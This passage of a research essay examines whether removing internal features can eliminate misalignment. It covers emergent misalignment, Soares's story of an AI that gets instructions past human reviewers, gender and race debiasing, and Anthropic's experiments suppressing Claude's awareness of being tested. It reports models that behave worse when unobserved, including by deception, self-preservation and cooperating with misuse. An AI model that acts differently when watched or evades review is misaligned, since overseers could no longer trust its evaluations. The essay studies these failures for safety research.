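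Wang and colleagues also ranked features by their change in activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that elicit misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, and someone reading the list would probably have noticed them. But this ranking also depended on the clean model, and the team had no equivalent way to check which features caused the behaviour.

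Short training may itself make misalignment more likely to sit in a few features. When a few thousand examples all point the same way, the easiest adjustment is probably to strengthen something the model already has. A goal that developed over months of training on many different tasks might not match any character the model already has, and these experiments don't show how it would be represented.

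### Different training, different directions

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that misalignment always uses the same few features. If it did, developers could compile a list once and check every new model against it. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on different bad datasets and, for each copy, extracted a misalignment direction from the average difference in its activations. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04.

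Ablating the wrong direction increased misalignment. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues also dispute that these models have acquired a general evil persona. They found that answers became less evil as prompts got further from the training data, measured in the original model's activations (average correlation −0.73). Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent trend. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies another route to misalignment and likewise reports nearly unrelated directions for different subjects, with no single "evilness" vector.

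These results are little evidence against misalignment being concentrated in a few features within a given model. Olmo's own direction accounted for about 70% of its misalignment, which is a lot for one direction. The results do make it less likely that one list of features would work everywhere. This conflicts somewhat with Ustaomeroglu and Qu, whose 20 features came from training on financial advice and also worked for vulnerable code. They used a different model and many features instead of one averaged direction, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

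### Five strong features or five hundred weak ones

All these searches look for features that each make a visible difference, so they would tend to miss misalignment that is spread thinly across many features. Suppose two models each have a goal that adds 5 points to the score for some harmful action, raising it from −3 to 2. By the usual logistic formula, the probability of the action rises from 5% to 88%. Five features carry the goal in one model, and five hundred carry it in the other. Suppose also that the features' effects add up, and that the developers examine every feature with an effect above 0.1.

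| | Goal in 5 features | Goal in 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each feature | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Total effect | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Features above the cut-off | 5 | 0 |
| Probability of harm before ablation | 88% | 88% |
| Probability of harm after ablation | 5% | 88% |

The developers of the second model would find nothing wrong, although its goal is exactly as strong as the first model's. Testing the features individually wouldn't help much either, because doubling one feature's activity changes the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

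They could lower the cut-off to 0.005. That would catch all 500 bad features, but suppose it also let in 20,000 harmless ones. Reading them all at a minute each would take about 340 hours. If the judge then missed 10% of the bad features and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, the probability of harm would fall to 8%, but 400 features the model needs would also be ablated. Even this result assumes that each of the 500 looks bad when read separately.

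The second group of developers could still remove the misalignment if the 500 features always rise and fall together. The features would then add up to a single direction in the activations, which the SAE has split into pieces. Developers could find that direction by averaging the difference between good and bad answers, as was done in Olmo, but only if they have good and bad answers to compare.

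The other possibility is that the effects don't simply add up. If a plan needs several steps in sequence, breaking one of them can stop it. Marks and colleagues found something like this when they studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They measured how much of the behaviour a set of components C could explain:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the intact model's score, m(C) is its score with everything outside C held at its average, and m(∅) is its score with everything held at its average. For sentences with a relative clause, a cut-off of 0.1 selected 86 components, which explained only 21% of the behaviour. Yet across the grammatical tasks tested, ablating just a few of the most important components eliminated the model's performance. Ablating a small set of components may therefore break a behaviour even when that set explains little of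 it. Whether this holds for a goal depends on whether the model has other ways to reach it.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An attribution cut-off can only be applied to features the SAE represents, so it can't be applied to the error terms, which held 1% to 15% of the variance in the original experiment. Marks and colleagues kept those terms in the model while they ablated features. In their grammar experiments, deleting the errors from the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the model, so the errors evidently contain more than noise.

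For gender, the omission did little harm, since the retrained probe didn't go back to its old rule. But gender is common in text, so training pushes an SAE to represent it well. An SAE could more easily miss a rare signal. Suppose a direction reaches a strength of 10 on one token in 10,000, and the total variance of the activations is 100. The direction contributes 10² / 10,000 = 0.01 to that total, or one hundredth of one percent. The SAE could leave it out with almost no effect on its training score, even if the computation on those few tokens led the model to do something terrible. The missing part can therefore be important even when the error share is small.

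### Deception without a deceptive part

A better dictionary would help with all of this, but there may be misbehaviour that no dictionary can isolate. Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) argues that an AI can come to deceive people through a series of thoughts that are each harmless and useful. In the essay's deliberately elaborate story, an AI sends experiments to a biology lab run by humans. Training has given the AI internal mechanisms that shut down any thought about deceiving the humans.

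The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about that, since such thoughts come too close to deception. It sees only an obstacle, and its attempts to analyse it keep stalling. So it translates the situation into an abstract graph, a trick that has worked on other problems, and searches for a route to the goal. The route it finds is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests first, which gets the instructions past the reviewers. The mechanisms that block deceptive thoughts never operated on abstract graphs, and making them do so might ruin the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

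Soares doesn't expect real systems to behave this way. He argues that "deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts". Deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI reach its objective, and a system that is good at discovering useful facts will tend to discover this one, one way or another. If he is right, a judge who reads the influential features will find features for search, scheduling and analyzing delays, and can't ablate them without crippling the system.

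A judge could still notice that the story's graph has nodes for the individual operators and numbers for how carefully each of them tends to check the AI's work. A feature that tracks how closely people are checking would be worth investigating wherever it influenced a plan, even if nothing around it looked like deceit. Ablating it might not be right, however, since an honest assistant also needs to know who reviews what.

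Critics have also replied that an AI that actually wanted to avoid misleading its operators could use the same general intelligence to examine the finished schedule, see that its effect was to evade review, and reject it. That seems right, but safety would then depend on the AI's aims, which doesn't give developers a part to remove.

Experiments on current models favour the view that misalignment is concentrated in a small part of the model. *The Point of No Return* (2026) examined the point at which four reasoning models become committed to a deceptive answer. In each model, intervening on fewer than 10% of the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) suppressed the deception, including in situations the researchers had not used to find the heads. In a model with 1,000 heads, however, that could still mean nearly 100 components. Attention heads are also hard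 to interpret, as neurons are, which is why Marks and colleagues chose SAE features instead.

This evidence would not change Soares's view much, because Soares predicts in the essay that deception will look easy to train away while systems are immature, and will become hard to pin down only once they can recombine their skills in new ways. That makes the argument difficult to test on the models in these experiments. A fairer test would use a model that can reach the same deceptive result by several routes, and check whether it finds another when the obvious one is blocked.

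## What survives when a concept is removed

Research on demographic bias is a good place to test whether a removed concept can still influence a model, because researchers choose which attribute to remove and have labels for measuring what is left. Sometimes what is left is an inert trace, which a probe can detect but which affects no decision. In other cases the model still uses what is left, and the completeness premise fails only in these cases. However, an inert trace can become important again if developers retrain the model.

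### Word vectors that still grouped by gender

Before today's language models, programs often represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, called a word vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the gender bias of a word w by its component along the line between "she" and "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The debiasing method sets each word vector's component along a gender direction to zero, except for words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother".

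Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words that had been most biased before this treatment and used a standard algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the untreated vectors. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was higher, at 96.5%, for a second debiasing method that concentrated gender in one entry of each vector so that users could discard that entry.

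Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's bias but doesn't determine it. They argued that a classifier of job applications could easily learn the leftover information, but they didn't test whether it changed any decision.

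The same could happen with a goal. Developers might find a direction that tracks power-seeking and set it to zero, while the plans and associations that went with power-seeking stay as close together as before. A reading of zero along that direction would not be evidence that the goal was gone, because the developers had forced it to be zero.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Later methods came with mathematical guarantees. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't predict an attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activations. The "if" half is easy to see. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector, so if men and women have the same average vector, they get the same average score. LEACE makes the averages equal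 while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part associated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes a single direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a concept's direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations generally don't meet these conditions, so subtracting the direction usually lacks LEACE's guarantee.

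The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one entry of the activations is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, equally often, for women. The entry averages 0 for both groups, so training a linear probe on it doesn't help predict gender, but squaring it reveals everyone's gender. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) found that after three earlier erasure methods were used on real word vectors, linear classifiers recovered gender 54–60% of the time and nonlinear ones 93–96% of the time.

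They also developed a nonlinear method and tested all four methods on biographies to see whether the leftover information matters. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The "gap" is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the classifier's accuracy on women's professions and its accuracy on men's.

| Erasure method | Profession accuracy | Gap | Gender recovered by a nonlinear probe |
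|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 19.3 | 97.3% |
| INLP (linear) | 76.8% | 10.7 | 81.3% |
| RLACE (linear) | 78.6% | 11.8 | 90.9% |
| KCE (kernel-based) | 78.5% | 13.9 | 96.6% |
| Iskander and colleagues' method | 77.5% | 9.5 | 65.7% |

RLACE cut the gap by more than a third even though a probe could still identify gender 91% of the time. Much of the gender information the probe found must therefore have had no effect on the classifier. The nonlinear method made gender much harder to recover, but the gap was only 2.3 points smaller than with RLACE. A probe's accuracy in detecting an attribute is evidently a poor guide to how much a classifier uses it.

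Retraining even a linear classifier can restore some of the bias. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of biographies, and the bias gap in an existing profession classifier fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose slightly but the gap returned to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, offer a likely explanation. LEACE makes the averages for men and women equal over the whole population, while the gap compares men and women within the same profession. They prove that when a task with two classes is associated with an attribute, erasure can't equalise both the overall averages and the averages within each class without destroying the linear signal for the task.

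Their main example is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. In these images, 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without one. Suppose that a collapsed lung adds d points to a linear classifier's score. For the two groups to have the same average score, the tube must change the score by

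−(0.88 − 0.11) × d = −0.77d

Erasing the tube therefore removes most of the evidence of a collapsed lung in patients who have been treated for one. In the experiment, the AUC for telling treated collapsed lungs from images with neither condition fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while for untreated ones it fell from 0.89 to 0.81. A stronger classifier that was given the diagnosis could still detect the tube, with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 before erasure.

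He and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by equalising the averages within each diagnosis instead, which requires images of all four combinations of tube and diagnosis. In Marks and colleagues' ambiguous set, "male" and "professor" pick out the same people, so using LEACE to erase gender would erase profession too. SHIFT avoids this because its features come from general text. Developers trying to erase a goal they have seen only alongside good behaviour would risk erasing the good behaviour too.

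### How a proxy takes over

A proxy is another property correlated with a removed cue, through which the cue's influence can continue. In an invented example, a company trains a hiring model on its past decisions, which favoured men. The model gives 2.0 points for being a man, 1.0 for having played rugby, and some points for experience. Half the applicants are men. Rugby appears on the applications of 40% of men and 5% of women, and experience is unrelated to both gender and rugby. The average man scores higher than the average woman by

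2.0 + 1.0 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 2.35 points

Ablating the gender feature reduces this difference to 0.35, all of it due to rugby. Suppose the company then refits the remaining weights to match the old scores as closely as possible. Of the applicants who list rugby, 89% are men, compared with 39% of those who don't, so listing rugby raises the probability that an applicant is a man by 0.50. Being a man used to add 2.0 points to the score, so refitting adds 0.50 × 2.0 = 1.0 to the weight on rugby.

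| Model | Points for being a man | Points for rugby | Average advantage for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.35 |
| Gender ablated | 0 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Gender ablated, then refitted | 0 | 2.0 | 0.70 |

Someone guessing gender from the rugby feature alone would be right 67.5% of the time with any of these models, and would do just as well if the model gave rugby no weight. The feature would then be an inert trace, and the advantage would be zero. To find out whether the remaining feature affects scores, the company would have to change the rugby entry on some applications and compare the scores.

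Proxies for a goal could also survive its removal. A model that once sought power might have learned to request more computer access than its tasks require. Ablating its features for power could leave that habit in place, and later training might strengthen it if extra access helped the model finish its tasks.

### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested removing demographic information in language models that screen job applicants. The models read real résumés from information technology workers and decided whom to interview. Each résumé appeared in several versions that differed only in names and pronouns. Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement on fairness.

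These instructions worked when the prompt contained little else. Interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in four open-weight models. The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the instructions still in place, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

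To remove the bias, the team computed one direction u for race and one for gender from a separate, synthetic dataset. At every token and layer, they moved the activations v to the midpoint b between the two groups along each direction:

v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b) u

Gaps were usually under 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. In early trials, setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the two Gemma 3 models.

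The team also tested a proxy for race by anonymising the résumés and adding membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and removing the race and gender directions eliminated most of the difference. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and then using race. The same intervention would not have removed the effect in the rugby example, because rugby affects the score directly.

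Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the demographic details changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The edit had some side effects. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, the share of candidates accepted by the smaller Gemma 3 model rose from 53.5% to 67%. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this increase. Closing a 12-point gap by raising only the disadvantaged group would raise the average by 6 points, and this average rose by more than 13.

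The study is the best evidence from debiasing research that removing a concept can work better than telling a model to ignore it, and that the removal can carry over to new situations. But the team needed examples labelled by race and gender to find the directions, and pairs of otherwise identical résumés to confirm that the bias was gone. Developers could do the same for a goal only if they could write matching prompts with and without it.

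### Removing a bias without the knowledge behind it

A model may need to know that Jack is usually a man's name, even if it shouldn't assume that engineers are men. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablating SAE features in Gemma-2-9B could remove the assumption and keep the knowledge. They had the model assign genders and races to 400 names and 41 professions. For the names they measured accuracy. For the professions they measured how far the model's answers P departed from an even split R:

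KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

An even split between men and women scores zero, and calling everyone in a profession a man scores 0.69.

Shan and Mueller ablated the top 100 features in each layer. When they chose features by attribution on the race-and-names task, racial bias fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. The equivalent ablation for gender cut bias by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy. They conclude that the model's stereotypes depend on different mechanisms from its ability to recognise names. This is fairly convincing for race, but the gender result may just mean that the ablation had little effect, since nearly every profession's score stayed the same.

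Other ways of choosing features gave much worse results. One set of features reduced accuracy on names by 14.5% with little improvement in bias, and another raised racial bias by more than 95%. Even the successful ablation for race increased bias for janitors and carpenters while reducing it for engineers and sheriffs.

The most influential features also tended to be active on formal language, technical terms and academic writing rather than on race or gender. The model apparently associated this kind of language with certain groups. A person using SHIFT might well judge such features legitimate and keep them, since technical language is obviously connected to professions, and the proxy would then survive.

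The model also matched professions with levels of education, and on this task the attribution-based ablation raised bias by 75.5%, measured against American employment statistics. The model had given a mix of levels for teachers before the ablation, but afterwards it answered "Bachelor's degree" for all of them. It had lost the features it used to tell cases apart and fell back on a common answer. Ablating a misaligned goal might similarly leave a model with a default behaviour that nobody chose, and developers would have to check whether that default was any better.

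### When representing race less increases bias

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report on a model that needed a sensitive concept to avoid bias. They compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 before and after alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. When they asked directly whether "black" was related to words like "revolver", alignment training reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. They also had the models pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", without mentioning race. An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word about 50% of the time. The original model did so 64.1% of the time, and the aligned model 91.4%.

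The researchers found that the aligned version of a smaller Llama 3 model tended to represent "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours, while the original represented race and colour about equally. They hypothesise that alignment training taught the model to suppress bias when it represents race, so the suppression fails when it represents only colour. Interventions on the smaller aligned model support this. Replacing its activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning it instead on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced them to 42.4%.

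The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the words are ambiguous. Pairing the colour black with something unpleasant isn't necessarily a judgement about Black people, although Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased whenever someone could reasonably read it that way. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's rate was only 38.5%. Alignment training also changed many things besides how the model represents race, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing a concept.

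This result is compatible with the hiring study. The hiring models used race to choose candidates, so removing their representation of race helped. In the word-pairing task, representing race seems to have triggered restraint, so the model did better when that representation was stronger. A representation of deception could play either role, or both. If a model avoids misleading people partly by noticing that a planned answer would deceive them, ablating that representation could make it more deceptive.

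### Regrowth after further training

Even a completely removed concept may return if training continues. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They then disabled the half of each model's neurons most closely associated with place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it rose to 0.915.

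The concept had moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had represented something similar. In another small model, disabling a random half of the neurons did more damage, and the model recovered more slowly. Choosing neurons for their connection to the concept evidently didn't make the removal last longer. However, the models had to recognise place names to do well on the training task, so the experiment shows that a model can quickly relearn a concept it needs, but not that the concept would return without that pressure.

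Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried something similar with deception in DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. Each of ten cycles began by finding SAE features that were more active on deceptive statements than on truthful ones, using the score

score = maximum activity on deceptive statements / average activity on truthful statements

Each cycle then ablated up to 50 of the highest-scoring features and trained the model for five passes on 1,000 deceptive statements alone. The overall deception score dropped after each ablation and recovered during training. Over the ten cycles, the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

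Kapelko interprets this as evidence that deception is spread through the model and entangled with its general abilities. The experiment is too weak to establish that. "Deception" here meant producing a false statement on request, which is far simpler than misleading someone to achieve a goal. The deception score measures feature activity, so it could recover without the model becoming any better at deceiving. Retraining a tiny model on 1,000 statements over and over might also damage its language ability without any ablation, and most of the damage appeared during the retraining. Kapelko acknowledges not comparing the results with those from ablating random features.

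Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide better evidence of regrowth. They found that misalignment came back despite their penalty when training on bad data continued. To test whether the later layers had learned to bypass the penalty, they froze every layer after the one containing the penalised features. The misalignment still returned, most likely because the earlier layers had learned to represent it in a form that those features didn't cover.

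In all three experiments, the later training rewarded what the researchers had removed. SHIFT's retraining was different because the profession classifier could get every label right without using gender. A removed goal is therefore more likely to return if later training rewards something that only the bad goal produces, such as exploiting grading errors. If an honest model would earn the same rewards, there is less pressure for the goal to return, but the outcome may still depend on which rule is easier to relearn. An inert trace could then make the removed goal easier to relearn, as Lo and colleagues found with neurons that already represented something similar.

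## Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested

Developers who suppress something in a frontier model usually lack the labels that debiasing researchers use to measure what remains after their edits, so the verification premise is hard to meet. Anthropic has still tried suppressing evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested rather than used, in several Claude models. Its researchers weaken this representation and check whether the model behaves worse.

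### A cue that good behaviour may depend on

The classifier became more accurate once it could no longer use gender, but a model that relies on the test cue should behave worse without it. The size of the change indicates how much of its good behaviour depended on the cue. If the good behaviour depends on something else, such as recognising that an action would hurt someone, suppressing the cue should change little. Marks proposed this kind of check to distinguish models that otherwise behave alike.

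*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a simpler experiment that adds the cue in words. Two Claude models received a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so peralice calls it very tentative. The 34% could also be lower than the rate in real use, if the model sometimes recognised the test without the line.

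What a model writes doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified test settings 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The question itself may have prompted some of the recognition, but a model can evidently become better at spotting tests while writing about them less. Researchers call awareness that doesn't appear in the text "unverbalised".

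### Subtracting the cue from Claude

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on abilities and risks, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, describes how its researchers found directions for evaluation awareness. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was being tested, recorded the activations for each, and subtracted one from the other. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI that was simply having a conversation. While the model ran, they changed its activations a at every layer to

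a′ = a − 0.1 × v

where v is the direction, scaled so that its full strength matches the typical size of activations in the middle layer. A strength of 0.1 was about the most they could use without making the output visibly abnormal.

Because this is steering, not ablation, it can push a model that already takes a conversation to be real even further that way.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. Both experiments used automated audits, in which another AI model puts the model being tested through many risky scenarios and the transcripts are graded for misaligned behaviour.

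| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Directions suppressed | Testing versus conversation; fiction versus reality; two general "evaluation" directions | Recognising a test; being monitored; acting differently when observed |
| Directions that clearly raised misaligned behaviour | Testing versus conversation | All three |
| Level after suppression | Above normal Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below normal Sonnet 4.5 | Below normal Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
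| Largest increases | Cooperating with misuse; obeying harmful instructions from the system prompt | Cooperating with misuse |
| Smaller increases | Self-preservation or power-seeking; unprompted deception | Obeying harmful system prompts; unprompted deception |

As controls, the researchers subtracted directions built from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These directions had much smaller effects on Opus 4.6, and modest or insignificant effects on Mythos Preview.

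Steering mainly affected how far the models went along with other people's bad intentions. In separate tests, Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed anyone, framed anyone for a crime or sabotaged research, with or without steering. Its rates of sycophancy and of helping to deceive a user also stayed near zero. Steering didn't improve its scores on biology questions, so the experiment gave no sign that it had been hiding its ability. In Mythos Preview, the increase in deception came from small changes in the grader's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

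Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real request and the tests would be accurate.

An example from Mythos Preview makes the second explanation plausible. The model, playing a shopping assistant on a fictional criminal marketplace, refused to help buy highly enriched uranium. A tool that translates activations into words described the model's state as "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". If a model represents a test and a manipulative user together, subtracting its representation of the test may also weaken its representation of the manipulative user.

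For newer models, Anthropic has reported more on how common the awareness is. In June, it found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, it reported that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. A score that high means a grader connected the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because a grader can link awareness to a choice without showing that the model would have chosen differently without it. A suppression experiment can test whether it would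 have.

### Models trained to act differently when tested

Nobody knows in advance how Claude would act if it were sure that nobody was testing it. Researchers can know this about a model organism, because they train the behavior into it. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write Python type hints (optional notes on the kind of data that code handles) when tested but not in deployment. The model also learned to treat any dealings with a certain fictional company as a test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, steering this model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints.

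Because Hua's team chose the behaviour, they could tell that steering moved the model towards how it was meant to act when deployed. The Claude experiments have no known intended behaviour to compare against. But type hints are a harmless habit that the team planted with a known cue, so this success doesn't show that steering would uncover a motive formed during ordinary training.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism with a less specific cue. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation or the sign in its reasoning while still printing the sign. The sign therefore labels individual answers as "aware" even when the reasoning doesn't mention a test.

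The table shows how often the sign appeared, in percent, when the team tried to convince the model that it was not being tested. In every column, the prompt told the model that it belonged to the fictional family. The last column uses a direction from Hua's team.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told it is deployed | Told it is not being evaluated | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
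| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Adding a sentence to the prompt that said there was no evaluation nearly eliminated the sign of test awareness, while steering left it on most of the general knowledge questions. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that steering vectors work less well than prompts. But the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Steering beat the sentence about deployment on all 14 datasets in the comparison. The team points out that a deployed model can still be undergoing a test, which may explain this result.

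The sentence "this is not an evaluation" may also have worked partly because of the training. The invented documents tie the sign to being evaluated, so the sentence denies the exact condition for printing it. A frontier model that suspects a test has no particular reason to believe such a sentence and might find it suspicious, whereas steering doesn't depend on the model believing what it is told.

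*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) compared rewriting prompts with steering, using six small models and 200 prompts that the models had classified as tests. Rewriting a prompt to remove features typical of exams, such as multiple-choice formatting, changed the classification 48.2% of the time on average. Steering changed it 27.0% of the time, and the two together changed it 70.5% of the time. If the methods succeeded and failed independently, the combination would have worked about 62% of the time, so each seems to help somewhat where the other fails. Steering worked better in the larger models, reaching about 40% in the two largest. However, the experiment measured only whether the models called a prompt a test, and a model can change that answer without changing how it behaves.

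Donnelly and colleagues report that Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem changed models' safety-related behaviour by steering their awareness of being tested, but the direction of the change varied between models. Amelie Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

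### How much awareness is left

If suppression is incomplete, the experiment can underestimate how much a model's good behaviour depends on the cue. Anthropic checked how complete the suppression was for Opus 4.6 on the blackmail test, which it considers one of its less realistic tests. The researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They applied it to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each run and counted Opus 4.6 as aware in that run if any answer suggested it was thinking about a test.

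Without steering, the rate of unverbalised awareness was very high. Steering reduced it substantially, but it remained fairly high even though the model had almost stopped mentioning tests. This makes the blackmail result less reassuring, since the model may have refrained from blackmail because it still represented the scenario as a test.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of runs in which a model represents a test, a its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Then

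observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Suppose a model helps with 2% of harmful requests when it is aware of being tested and 20% when it isn't. If it is aware in 90% of runs, the observed rate is 3.8%. If suppression reduces awareness to 60% of runs, the observed rate rises to 9.2%, still less than half the 20% that matters for real use. Developers can calculate the 20% from the two observed rates if they know how often the model was aware in each case. But if their tool wrongly indicates that awareness fell to 30%, they will get 11.9% instead.

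The available tools may not be accurate enough for this. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and their own activation oracles could predict from the activations whether the section sign would appear. The tools worked best just before the reasoning began, where the best probe, readout and oracle had median AUCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts. The direction that had steered the model's awareness most effectively was no better than guessing at this point, with an AUC of 0.49.

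These scores may underestimate how well such tools detect awareness of safety tests. The organism printed its sign mostly in response to exam-like questions, and was slightly less likely to print it where the original model had remarked on someone's intention to test it. Anthropic's own tools also gave at least one sensible result, detecting evaluation awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in audits but only about 0.3% of its turns in real coding work at the company. However, a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the tool that translates activations into words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

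### Other explanations for worse behaviour

Incomplete suppression can hide a model's dependence on the cue, but steering can also make a model seem to depend on the cue when it doesn't. Subtracting any vector from a model's activations at every layer might disrupt the model enough to weaken its refusals. The directions about trains are a fairly good control for this, since subtracting them at the same strength did less harm.

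Controls that subtract an unrelated direction, such as one about trains, don't rule out a more specific kind of damage. If the test direction also carries suspicion of the user, subtracting it would make the model worse at noticing misuse, which the control would not do. Developers could check for this by asking the steered model to classify requests as harmful or harmless. If it became worse at that task, at least part of the rise in misuse would come from poorer recognition. If it still classified requests accurately but helped with more of the harmful ones, it would be more likely that the model had previously behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

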